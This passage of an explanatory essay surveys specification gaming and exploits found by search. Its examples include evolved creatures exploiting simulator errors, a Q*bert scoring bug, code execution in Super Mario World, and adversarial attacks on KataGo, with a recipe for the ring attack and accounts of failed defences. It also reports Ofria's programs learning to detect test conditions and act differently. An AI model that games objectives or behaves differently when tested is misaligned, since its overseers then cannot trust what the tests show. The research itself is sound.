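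To illustrate the effect of the longer step with made-up numbers, suppose a cell moves downwards at 1 metre per second. It can sink at most 1 millimetre into the floor during a step of one thousandth of a second, and at most 10 millimetres during a step ten times as long. If the floor pushes back like a stiff spring, with a force proportional to the depth, the energy it can give the cell is proportional to the square of the depth. The deeper cell can therefore receive up to a hundred times as much energy. This energy does not come from the cell's own motion, because nothing slowed the cell on the way down.

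Cheney's team increased the damping where robots touched the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed the calculation of the time step.

Any creature that moved fast enough could exploit the error in Sims's simulator. Cheney's robots could also influence the size of the error, because their body design determined how accurately the program simulated them. The problem arose from letting a candidate's own design set the accuracy of its test; neither the step-length rule nor the corrective force was a mistake in itself.

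### An aircraft brake and a pile of carbon atoms

The software engineer Robert Feldt used evolution to write control programs for a system that stops aircraft as they land. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and a computer sets the braking pressure on the drums. The controller had to handle aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kg, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second (Feldt 1998, *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*). It had to stop them without exceeding the limits of the brakes, the airframe or the pilot.

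Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The controllers were braking so hard that the force became too large for the program to store, and the stored value sometimes rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does after 999,999. A force of zero meant no stress on the aircraft or its pilot, which earned a perfect score, even though the force on a real aircraft would have been enormous.

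The collection calls this a floating-point overflow, which is a little odd because in standard floating-point arithmetic, the usual way of storing fractions, a number that grows too large becomes "infinity". Whole numbers roll over instead, so the program may have converted the force to a whole number, or the story may have changed slightly in the retelling.

The speed of the discovery suggests that the flaw was easy to trigger. A controller only had to apply very high pressure, so a human tester who tried the brake at full pressure might well have found the flaw quickly too. But Feldt's department had used this braking system in earlier research and already had a simulator for it. If that simulator contained the overflow, earlier users had either missed it or left it unfixed.

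Feldt (1998) wrote that the environment used to evaluate evolved programs must be free from errors, calling it "a single point of failure". He wanted to generate many versions of a program that would not all fail on the same input, but a single simulator scored every version, so one bug in it could introduce flaws into all of them. He then turned this problem into a method, proposing in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999) to evolve programs early in a project to learn which inputs are difficult and what effect each requirement has.

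William Punch, a computer scientist, worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the football-shaped buckyball. The physicists supplied a well-tested formula for the energy between atoms, which the search used as its objective. The search returned a very low-energy arrangement in which all the atoms sat on a single point.

Some standard formulas for the energy between atoms have this weakness. The Buckingham potential, for example, combines a repulsion that levels off at short distances with an attraction that grows without limit. It works well at ordinary distances, but as two atoms approach the same point, the calculated energy falls towards minus infinity, so a search for the lowest energy will push them together unless something prevents it. Chemists who use the formula know this and start with the atoms a sensible distance apart.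 Punch's physicists patched their model to rule out the overlap, but they ended the collaboration after the next run produced a low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law.

### Tricks that needed no error

In many of the popular stories about simulated creatures, the physics program worked correctly. When Sims first scored walkers on their average speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Falling turned their height into speed, and some somersaulted to travel further. Sims solved this by letting each creature collapse and settle before measuring its speed.

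Peter Krcah had similar trouble when he evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being tall towers that stood still. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Ordinary jumpers in the first experiments were about 15 cm tall and cleared about 7 cm. Under the new rule, some creatures scored nearly ten times higher without jumping. They had a heavy head on a long pole and kicked the foot of the pole upwards as they toppled.

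Taylor and Massey found it surprisingly hard to get the reward for forward movement right. Some of their swimmers gave one big push and then coasted to a halt. Others began the test folded up and unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass.

A simple test for telling the two kinds of exploit apart is whether the trick would still score if someone built the creature. A real tower picks up speed as it falls, so the fault was in the objective. The swimmer exploited an error in the physics program, because twitching gives a real swimmer no free energy. The carbon-atom exploit would also fail in reality, because the physicists' model was wrong about carbon. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* classifies it under badly specified objectives, which is understandable because the model was itself the objective.

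Only the simulator errors bear much on the claim about attackers. Anyone can look for a gap in an objective by reading it and asking how to cheat, but someone who knows exactly what the experimenter asked for may still not see a flaw in the physics code. This makes simulator errors more like the flaws that attackers use.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-documented example from reinforcement learning is a 2019 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. They put two teams of simulated players, called agents, in an arena with walls, boxes and ramps. One team hid and the other searched for them. If all the hiders stayed out of sight, each hider received a reward of +1 and each seeker −1. If a seeker saw any hider, the rewards were reversed. The agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp. The seekers could not move for the first 96 of a game's 240 time steps, which gave the hiders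 time to move the boxes and ramps.

Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports when each strategy appeared:

| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early games | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls |
| About 100 million | Seekers push ramps up to the forts and climb in |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
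| Almost 390 million | Seekers climb onto boxes and ride them around |
| 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes in advance |

The first four did not surprise the researchers, who thought after the fourth that the experiment had probably run its course. Baker said the team was "definitely surprised" by the fifth, which they called box surfing.

Box surfing depended on a simplification in the simulated physics, not a numerical error. Packt Hub, a technology news site, explains that the agents moved by applying forces to themselves, so an agent standing on a box could grab it and carry it along. A person who tries this on a real box gets nowhere, because their feet push the box backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards. The simulated agent could move without pushing against anything.

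Two other tricks used errors in contact physics, the part of the simulator that handles touching objects. Hiders learned to get rid of ramps, which they did by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles, according to Inverse, a science and technology site. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves into the air. Hiders also grabbed a box and ran away with it forever, but this was due to a gap in the rewards. It happened only in rare cases, when the researchers had not penalised agents for leaving the play area.

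The clearest physics errors were incidental to the six main strategies. The first four strategies needed no flaw in the physics, the fifth used a shortcut, and the sixth defended against the fifth.

Baker told Inverse that the agents played nearly 500 million games in five days, with about 4,000 running at once. The number of games does not show that box surfing is hard to think of. Climbing onto a box became much more useful once the hiders had locked the ramps away. A reinforcement learner also has to make a move by chance before reward can strengthen it, while a child who saw that boxes could be dragged might try standing on one straight away.

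Scale mattered for this kind of search. OpenAI found that agents that learned from smaller batches of experience never reached even the fourth strategy in the allotted number of games. OpenAI also wrote that agents "quite often" find a way to exploit the environment or the physics engine, but gave no more precise rate in that account.

### What ninety stories can show

Most of these episodes reached a wide audience through *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Its organisers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and received 90. They chose 32, involving more than 50 researchers, for a "greatest hits" collection. The people who ran the experiments became co-authors, so most of the stories are first-hand.

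The authors argue that surprises are common in this work but mostly go unpublished. Their reasoning is that the results of many programs can't be known without running them, so even the person who wrote an evolutionary algorithm can't tell from the code what it will produce. It is also often easier for a search to exploit a loophole than to solve the intended problem. They say researchers usually fix the bug, repeat the experiment and publish only the version that worked. Journals have little interest in how surprised the researchers were, so the stories are passed on as gossip at conferences.

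They are probably right about the literature. Taylor and Massey give some independent support, since they described a whole project, not just its funniest moment, and needed checks for exploding creatures throughout. But the theoretical argument shows only that surprise is possible, because a program can be unpredictable in principle and still do roughly what its author expects nearly every time.

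The 90 stories don't show how often such surprises happen, because nobody counted the runs without one. Ninety surprises would be 30% of 300 experiments but less than 1% of 10,000. Some contributors may also have had many surprises and sent in only the best. The paper suggests surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would help, although the answers would still depend on memory.

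Later lists also omit how many systems behaved as intended. One is the well-known public list of similar examples that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept since 2018. It draws on published work and reader submissions, and it covers reinforcement learning more fully.

A selected list is better evidence about variety. It shows that searches can exploit integration errors, collision code, overflows and badly behaved formulas, and that researchers working separately kept finding the same kinds of problems. It probably exaggerates how strange a typical exploit is, because the editors chose stories that would surprise and entertain people.

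Two of the stories resemble attacks more closely than the physics exploits do. In 1997, a class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One student's evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. This is an ordinary denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker exhausts a computer's resources. A limit on board size would have stopped it.

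The other comes from Charles Ofria, who was studying self-copying programs that evolve inside a computer. He wanted to prevent them from copying themselves any faster, so he tested every mutant in isolation and deleted those that outpaced their parents. The copying rate rose anyway. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying. When he changed the inputs to match the normal environment, the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so a fast mutant might pass the test by luck. On his third attempt, he succeeded by comparing the programs' copying rates with those of their ancestors during the run itself.

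Ofria's programs are the only example here of a search getting past a defender who kept responding, and they did it twice. Their method was familiar, though, because computer viruses that stay inactive when they detect an antivirus program's test environment exploit the same weakness.

### Ordinary errors and the problem of hindsight

Most of these exploits, once explained, turned out to rely on ordinary programming errors. Textbooks had long described how the Euler method adds energy to a swinging object. Programmers of games and simulators already knew that fast objects can pass into or through walls between time steps. In June 1996, the year before Feldt's experiment, the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost less than a minute after launch because its guidance software tried to store a number in a space too small to hold it. Existing defences would have prevented all three errors: a better integration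 method, a shorter time step and a check on the size of the number. By the test for novelty set out earlier, these flaws are new instances of known classes, so they reach level 2 at most.

In the video game NERO, players built walls to make robots find a way round, but the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls. The wiggle exploited a bug in the game's physics engine that was described as "little-known", so somebody must have known about it.

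*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* warns readers against dismissing such exploits as obvious. Once people know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The paper asks readers to make allowances for experimenters who failed to foresee the exploits.

Some of the evidence that people could have imagined these flaws dates from before the events, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. The textbooks had already been published, and Sims's warning about energy leaks was in print years before Taylor and Massey watched their creatures explode or Cheney's robots vibrated across the floor. According to the collection, searches in new simulators still surprise experienced researchers, but these researchers do develop better intuitions about what evolution will do. This suggests that some of the surprise came from inexperience.

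The warning applies more strongly to the idea that a person could easily have found the same exploits. Someone can know that simulators fail to conserve energy without knowing where a particular one fails. To predict what Cheney's robots would do, someone would have had to notice that a smaller body meant a longer time step, that a longer time step let cells sink into the floor, and that the force pushing them out could drive a robot along. Each of these facts is simple, so it is easy to believe afterwards that one would have put them together.

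## A bug in Q*bert, and what human players find

Few people apart from the researchers had looked closely at the simulators that Sims's and Cheney's creatures exploited. The Atari 2600 version of Q\*bert is a harder test. It went on sale in 1983, and people had been playing it for 35 years when a search found a previously unpublished way to score nearly a million points.

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and has to change the colour of each one. The main enemy is Coily, a purple snake that chases the player. In their 2018 paper *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter of the University of Freiburg trained programs to play Q\*bert and seven other Atari games. They wanted to show that a simple method from the 1970s could compete with newer ones, and were not looking for bugs.

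### How the search worked

Each program was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. Its input was the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and its output was a joystick movement. The team set the numbers with an evolution strategy, a kind of evolutionary algorithm that improves a single network in rounds.

In each round, the search made 798 copies of the current network and added different random noise to each. Every copy played one game. The search then ranked the copies by score and combined the noise from the best 50:

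new θ = θ + σ × (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here θ is the list of 1.7 million numbers, εᵢ is the noise in the i-th ranked copy, and σ sets the size of the noise. The weights w add up to 1 and fall with rank. The team's formula gives the best copy about 8% of the total weight and the fiftieth about 0.02%.

The Freiburg team used the raw game score as the objective. Many researchers clip rewards during training, so that a large bonus counts no more than a small one. Without clipping, the search favoured any behaviour that scored many points, even if it had little to do with winning. Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours, and the team did three runs per game.

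### Free deaths and blinking platforms

The search found two odd ways to score in Q\*bert. In one, the player's character waits for Coily to come close and then jumps off the pyramid. Coily follows and dies, which earns points, and the character can repeat the trick indefinitely. The team first thought the points earned back the lost life. Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* quotes that explanation from an early version of the paper. In the final version, the team writes that the game does not count the jump as a lost life, though they did not know why.

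In the other trick, the character finishes the first level with a particular sequence of moves, and the game fails to go on to the second. The platforms blink, the character can still hop around, and the score rises rapidly until the time limit. The best published score for a learning program had been about 24,000, and this trick raised it to nearly a million. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it repeatedly went back to zero.

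The team could not explain this bug either. Inverse reports that the same trained network played 30 evaluation games, each beginning with a random delay of up to 30 moves, and triggered the bug in 8 of them. Training had apparently produced a routine that worked from some starting points but failed from most.

This is a rare case where we can roughly estimate how often such a find occurs. With the team's final settings, one of three Q\*bert runs reached the huge score, and the other two averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points. A rival evolution strategy, given the same training time, never averaged more than 12,775 in its three runs. The main search had 24 runs across all eight games, and the paper describes bugs only in Q\*bert. The total number of attempts is higher, because the team also tried five other values for the number of parents.

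In most of the other games, the optimizer found nothing as clever. In Seaquest, the player's submarine typically dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and ran out of oxygen.

### Who already knew about the tricks

Human players had already found the free-death trick. Atari Compendium, an online catalogue of Atari bugs, credits the player Tom E. Swingle with a version in which the character jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right. It lists the Freiburg version, a jump to the left from a nearby cube, as a similar glitch. The trick is a level 1 find because it surprised the researchers but not the people who knew the game well.

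The evidence that nobody knew about the blinking platforms is weaker than news reports suggested. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* said that no human player was believed to have found the tricks, which was already wrong about the free deaths. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that the behaviour didn't look right, but he did not know the Atari version's code.

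Some players thought they had seen the bug before. In *Qbert infinite points*, a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), one player recalled triggering it often enough to be sure that the fault was in the game. It happened when Coily was on the board and the player moved the joystick during the end-of-level bonus. The player's character usually fell to its death soon afterwards, and the player never noticed the extra points. Someone in another thread remembered seeing it once on a real console. Both wrote after the bug had been in the news, so they may have been mistaken, and other keen players said they had never seen it.

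If these memories are accurate, people had come across the glitch without realising how much it could raise their score. A search that ranks everything by score would be very unlikely to miss that. This is a real advantage over human players, though it comes more from consistently tracking the score than from inventiveness.

Other players suspected a fault in the emulator, the software that imitates the console. One player, Glen Sampson, ruled this out within about a month by reproducing the bug on his own Atari. To trigger it, he had to pause for a split second after finishing the level before moving. Without the pause, according to the Atari Compendium, a red Coily appears and the next round starts normally.

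### A possible explanation

In July 2020 a contributor called ChildOfCv proposed a cause in *AI beats Qbert in all new way*, a thread that LS650 (2018) had started. The game stores the horizontal positions of falling objects in a short table, with one entry for each row of the pyramid below the top. The countdown for the end-of-level bonus comes directly after this table in memory.

A separate bug sometimes makes Coily move two squares at once. ChildOfCv suggested that this can take him into a row below the bottom of the pyramid. The table has no entry for that row, so the game writes his horizontal position over the countdown. Because it keeps doing so, the countdown never reaches zero and the bonus never ends.

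ChildOfCv called this a theory and had not yet confirmed it by looking at the console's memory during the glitch. It fits the earlier player's recollection that Coily had always been on the board. If it is correct, the bug is a write past the end of a table, closely related to a buffer overflow, and a check on Coily's row number would have prevented it. The search would then have found, at level 2, a new instance of a well-known class of bug.

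### A key that reappeared

A discovery in another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, is harder to classify. The player explores a series of chambers and collects keys and treasure. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, so a reinforcement learning algorithm gets almost no rewards to learn from.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, got round this by recording their own play, using a tool that let them rewind mistakes. They started the program near the end of the recording. Once at least a fifth of its attempts matched their score from that point, they moved the start back a little, repeating this until the program could play from the beginning.

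The program scored 74,500 points against their 71,500. It collected more diamonds and took a different route by using a key that reappears after enough time. Salimans and Chen describe the key as a feature of the game that was "unknown to us", but the notes published with their code, *atari reset*, call it a flaw in the emulator.

If the game's designer meant the key to come back, its return was not a flaw. The researchers called themselves novices, and experts had reported scores more than ten times as high as their demonstration, so some of those experts may well have known about the key. The evidence supports level 1 at most. It also doesn't show how often a search would find the key, because training took 128 graphics processors two weeks and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat it.

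### Programs that look for bugs on purpose

Game companies have good reason to automate the search for bugs, and studies of their tools provide counts, which the anecdotes lack. Wuji, a system from 2019, combined an evolutionary algorithm with reinforcement learning. It rewarded programs for exploring as well as for winning, since a player who only wants to win will stay away from parts of the game where many bugs are. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) looked for crashes, situations where the player gets stuck, poor balance and invalid states in one simple game and two commercial ones.

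Like any search with an oracle, Wuji could miss faults outside that list. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a study of bug reports at the games company NetEase found that graphical glitches were common and that tests that check only for crashes miss them.

Newer systems use language models both to play the game and to judge whether something has gone wrong. In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested one such system on 20 tasks from two commercial online games. It detected 15 bugs, while the best of the older methods, which included Wuji, detected 9. It also found four previously unknown bugs.

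The paper says these included new types, such as a "hang interaction bug". Judging by the name, this is a familiar fault that earlier tools could not detect, so it probably doesn't reach level 3.

Many studies plant bugs in a game and count how many the program finds. This gives a clear percentage but little evidence of whether the program can find unknown bugs. For *Towards Automated Video Game Testing*, Politowski, Guéhéneuc and Petrillo (2022) showed such work to game developers, and one objected, "You don't want to find the bugs you already know about".

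The latest count partly answers that objection. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) tested models on an unreleased role-playing game that none of them could have read about. Maniar and Banatt, who work at Riot Games, planted 48 bugs and told each model to complete quests and report anything that did not behave as expected. The two best models each found 31 of the planted bugs. One also found 10 bugs that nobody had planted, and the other found 11. A separate model checked every report against the game's code. It confirmed 66 of the 67 reports from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could not settle the other one.

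Unlike the Freiburg search, these models could report a fault that brought them no points. But the faults Maniar and Banatt describe from ordinary play are mundane. In a typical one, the character got stuck between a cart and a large rock.

### How players run their own code in Super Mario World

Human players have found the strangest known exploits in video games. Speedrunners compete to finish games as fast as possible, and many categories allow any glitch. Tool-assisted players prepare their button presses beforehand on an emulator, which lets them step through a game one frame at a time and return to any saved moment.

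In Super Mario World (1990), players can jump from one of the first levels straight to the closing credits. A player called Jeffw356 discovered this on an emulator. Hackaday's *Reprogramming Super Mario World from Inside* (2015) describes how the speedrunner SethBling then did it by hand on a real console. Kotaku reported that people had once thought this nearly impossible for a human. By 2020 the record for finishing the game was 41 seconds.

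The trick relies on the fact that a computer's memory holds both data and instructions, and both are just numbers. The console's processor will treat any numbers as instructions if something directs it to them. In a tool-assisted version from January 2014, Masterjun (2014), in *Submission #4156*, describes roughly these steps:

1. The player moves objects to exact places on the screen, or makes them disappear there. The game records their positions in memory, so the player is in effect writing chosen numbers.
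2. A glitch swaps the item in the mouth of Yoshi, Mario's dinosaur, for a flying block. A further glitch then creates a type of object that the finished game never uses.
3. The game tries to look up the code for that type of object. It gets a wrong address, which sends the processor to the numbers from step 1.
4. Those numbers direct the processor to the part of memory that records which buttons the player is pressing. From then on, the button presses are the program.

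A machine pressing buttons on the equivalent of eight controllers could send 48 bytes per frame, or almost 2,900 bytes a second. Players later used similar bugs to turn the game into a version of Nintendo's 2015 game Super Mario Maker.

TASVideos describes a later route that uses an ordinary buffer overflow. The game unpacks graphics into a 3,072-byte buffer without checking their size. Corrupted graphics can spill more than 50,000 bytes past the end and overwrite a routine that the game runs constantly.

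These exploits are much more elaborate than anything the search did in Q\*bert, but they aren't a new kind of failure either. In 1988 the Morris worm used a buffer overflow to run its own code on computers across the early internet. Many modern systems block such attacks by not running code stored in memory meant for data.

### How new the players' glitches are

*Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) classifies 237 known glitches in four Mario games using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of the mistakes behind software flaws. The catalogue covered 179 of the glitches. The other 58, about a quarter, required seven new categories.

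This comes closer to level 3 than anything the searches found in games, but there are reasons to discount it somewhat. The largest new category contains 20 glitches in which badly placed boundaries let a player reach forbidden areas. Earlier studies of game glitches had similar categories, so people had already described this kind of failure outside the standard catalogue. In another 14 glitches, the game probably worked correctly and merely looked odd. Forward and colleagues also judged causes mainly from what happened on screen, without examining the code.

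### What the players had that the search lacked

No score-driven search appears to have found anything as deep as the Super Mario World exploits without help. One reason is that partial progress doesn't raise the score, as in Thompson's failed early experiments. Suppose a trick works only when each of four objects is in one particular position out of 256. There are about 4.3 billion possible arrangements, and a Freiburg run had time for a few million games at most. In Q\*bert, by contrast, the score began to rise as soon as the glitch occurred.

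A programmer could reward the search when it puts the right numbers into memory, but only after someone has worked out which numbers those are, and working that out takes most of the effort.

Players worked this out by studying the machine. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021) notes that many speedrunning techniques require extensive knowledge of a game's logic or code. People have disassembled these games, translating the numbers on the cartridge back into readable instructions. Kotaku described a video by SethBling that shows the game's memory as grey dots beside the play, so viewers can follow each change. Masterjun thanked one person for help with low-level programming and two for getting the run to work on a real console.

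They also had a great deal of time. Masterjun's run appeared more than 23 years after the game's release. In The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker, players suspected for years that they could get past a certain barrier before one did it by accident. Repeating it took several more years.

The comparison somewhat understates what machines can find. Forward and colleagues found that glitch hunters seldom use fuzzing, running a program on many generated inputs and watching for faults. The lack of a machine-made equivalent may be partly because few people have tried to produce one. The Freiburg search also needed only ten hours to find a high-scoring trick that players had missed, or at least failed to recognise, for decades.

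An accident is often enough to start people looking for an exploit. According to Particle.news' *Speedrunners Demonstrate First Arbitrary Code Execution in Super Mario Bros*, players found a way to run their own code in Super Mario Bros after someone posted a clip of a related game crashing. Searches can produce many such accidents. In Q\*bert, the search found the glitch, and players discovered the necessary pause and proposed a cause.

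## A trained attacker that beat superhuman Go programs

The Q\*bert search was designed to maximize points, and it found the bug as a by-product. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) built a search solely to beat one opponent, KataGo, which was then the strongest Go program anyone could download.

In 2019, Adam Gleave and other researchers had trained attackers against simulated humanoid fighters. Some of the attackers won without fighting, by collapsing into odd postures that made the opponent lose its balance, because its training had never included such behaviour. But those opponents were clumsier than people, so a more capable program might not have had the same weakness. KataGo was a much harder target because it played Go far better than any human.

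### How the attacker learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a rating for each possible move and an estimated chance of winning. Before moving, the program uses the network to look ahead through continuations, and each position it examines counts as one visit. With no look-ahead, KataGo plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move.

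KataGo stayed frozen while the attacker trained, so it could not learn from its losses. The attacker's network started from random numbers and was trained to beat KataGo. The researchers could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but they did not use the numbers inside it. Anyone who runs a copy of the program has at least this much access. The attacker used it to look ahead. A normal Go program assumes that its opponent will reply as it would, but the attacker took the replies from KataGo's network.

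A random player almost never beats KataGo, so an untrained attacker would have had no wins to learn from. The team therefore started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it to the next version once it was winning more than half its games. After the attacker reached the strongest version, the team gradually increased KataGo's look-ahead to 131,072 visits. The attacker also learned from its losses, because its training included side tasks such as predicting which player would end up owning each point.

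The team estimated that training the finished attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. A later estimate was 10%. The attacker's network was also small, needing about a fiftieth as much computation as KataGo's to evaluate a position.

### Winning by getting KataGo to pass

The first attack disappointed many Go players. A game of Go ends when both players pass. People then agree which stones are dead, meaning they could not avoid capture, and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these games had no such step, so an area counted as a player's territory only if no enemy stones stood in it.

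The attacker secured one corner and scattered weak stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the weak stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without look-ahead.

Critics suspected that KataGo had passed the way a polite human would, in a game it had won by any normal standard. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off the program's features for human-style play, and that it lost under rules it had trained on. The network's estimates support them. After KataGo's last move before passing, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, although it was one move from losing by 86.

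The error was real but shallow. The attack stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits, and it showed little about whether the program understood Go. The team blocked the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had useful moves, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

The patch created a new flaw. In some standoffs, whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should pass, but the patched KataGo had to play. Another attacker, which the team had started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up these standoffs and win.

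### A ring that looked safe

The team then trained a new attacker against the patched program, again starting from random weights. This attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, surround the ring, and capture it.

In one game the team analysed, the attacker played so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. In one part of the board, the attacker then placed a few stones that looked dead. KataGo surrounded them with stones that joined into a ring. Over more than 100 moves, the attacker closed in on the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time up to move 189, with moves that the team thought a person might find after a few months of play. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

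Look-ahead helped KataGo, but even huge amounts did not solve the problem:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, a move can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions in which it had one last chance to save the game, and it chose a losing move in all five.

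The attacker beat KataGo, a program that beat professionals, but it played badly against anyone else. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and in a month of public play on the online server KGS it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. It beat KataGo by exploiting that program's weakness, and giving it more look-ahead than it had in training did not make it stronger.

### Why rings fooled the program

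KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an article about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours at each stage of the calculation. Wu thinks the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone.

Suppose a line of stones has six liberties. The network passes its running count from stone to stone, and the count stops at the ends of the line with a total of six. If the ends join to form a ring, the count has no end to stop at, so it can include the same liberties two or three times. The network then evaluates the group as if it had twelve or eighteen liberties and rates it as safe.

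Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. When he edited positions to break the ring but leave the rest of the fight intact, the misjudgement went away. Wang and colleagues found the same in a position from a real game, where changing the colour of one stone dramatically changed the network's evaluation.

The faulty method persisted because it nearly always works. Wu estimates that large rings in any danger occur in fewer than one in 1,000 natural games. In top professional play, they come up once every few years. Self-play training therefore put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated way of counting.

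### Who already knew about rings

Specialists had noticed the weakness before the attacker found it. In a post that luigi quotes in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu recalls that people had found a few years earlier that programs of this type often misjudged ring-shaped groups. He had tested two others, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, and both had trouble. He thought the new part was automating a program to aim for such positions.

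Wang's team learned of the weakness only after training the attacker. They also say nobody knew it could produce wins consistently. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo as a practice partner since 2019, and the team knew of no one who had exploited it this way.

The misjudgement itself is a level 1 find, because experts on these programs had already described it. The reliable method of forcing a ring and winning with it seems to have been new to everyone, so it is level 2. The difference matters in practice because a known error that turns up once in a thousand games is easy to ignore until someone can produce it on demand.

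Level 3 is hard to justify. By 2014, researchers had shown that image classifiers that do well on ordinary pictures can fail badly on inputs chosen to mislead them. The ring is a similar failure in a board game. The earlier test for novelty, whether an existing defence would have stopped the flaw, is inconclusive here because nobody has a reliable general defence against misleading inputs.

Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without retraining, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program, and the attacker was still planning its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

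At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues separately trained an attacker against a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero. The attacker won 65% of games when the victim had 800 visits. One of Wang's co-authors, commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, thought the attacker had found a different exploit, because a published board from one of its games did not look like the result of capturing a ring. The evidence for this is limited, since Timbers and colleagues did not publish full games from their latest attack.

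### Playing the attack by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a member of Wang's team and a strong amateur, learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games, then played it without a computer's help. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest program available on the server at the time. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website.

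Other people soon repeated the attack against KataGo and four more programs. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives a short recipe for it, although its author had at first assumed that no human could copy the attacker. Roughly, the player starts a small group inside the program's territory, lets the program surround it, quietly surrounds the program's surrounding stones, and begins to fill their liberties, while the program usually plays elsewhere.

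A skilled player could understand the attack, adapt it and use it on programs that the attacker had never faced. It did not depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could remember. This counts against the idea that a machine's exploits would be beyond human comprehension. But before the search produced examples, people who knew that rings confused these programs had not worked out how to use this to win.

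### Three defences, and attackers trained to beat them

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions containing rings, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker was losing every game against a version of KataGo that looked ahead. Wang's team then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing again as the original training had needed. The retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

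Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. If Wu's explanation was complete, this change might have removed the problem.

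New or retrained attackers beat all three. The last column includes the cost of any earlier attacker from which the training started:

| Defended program | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
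| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
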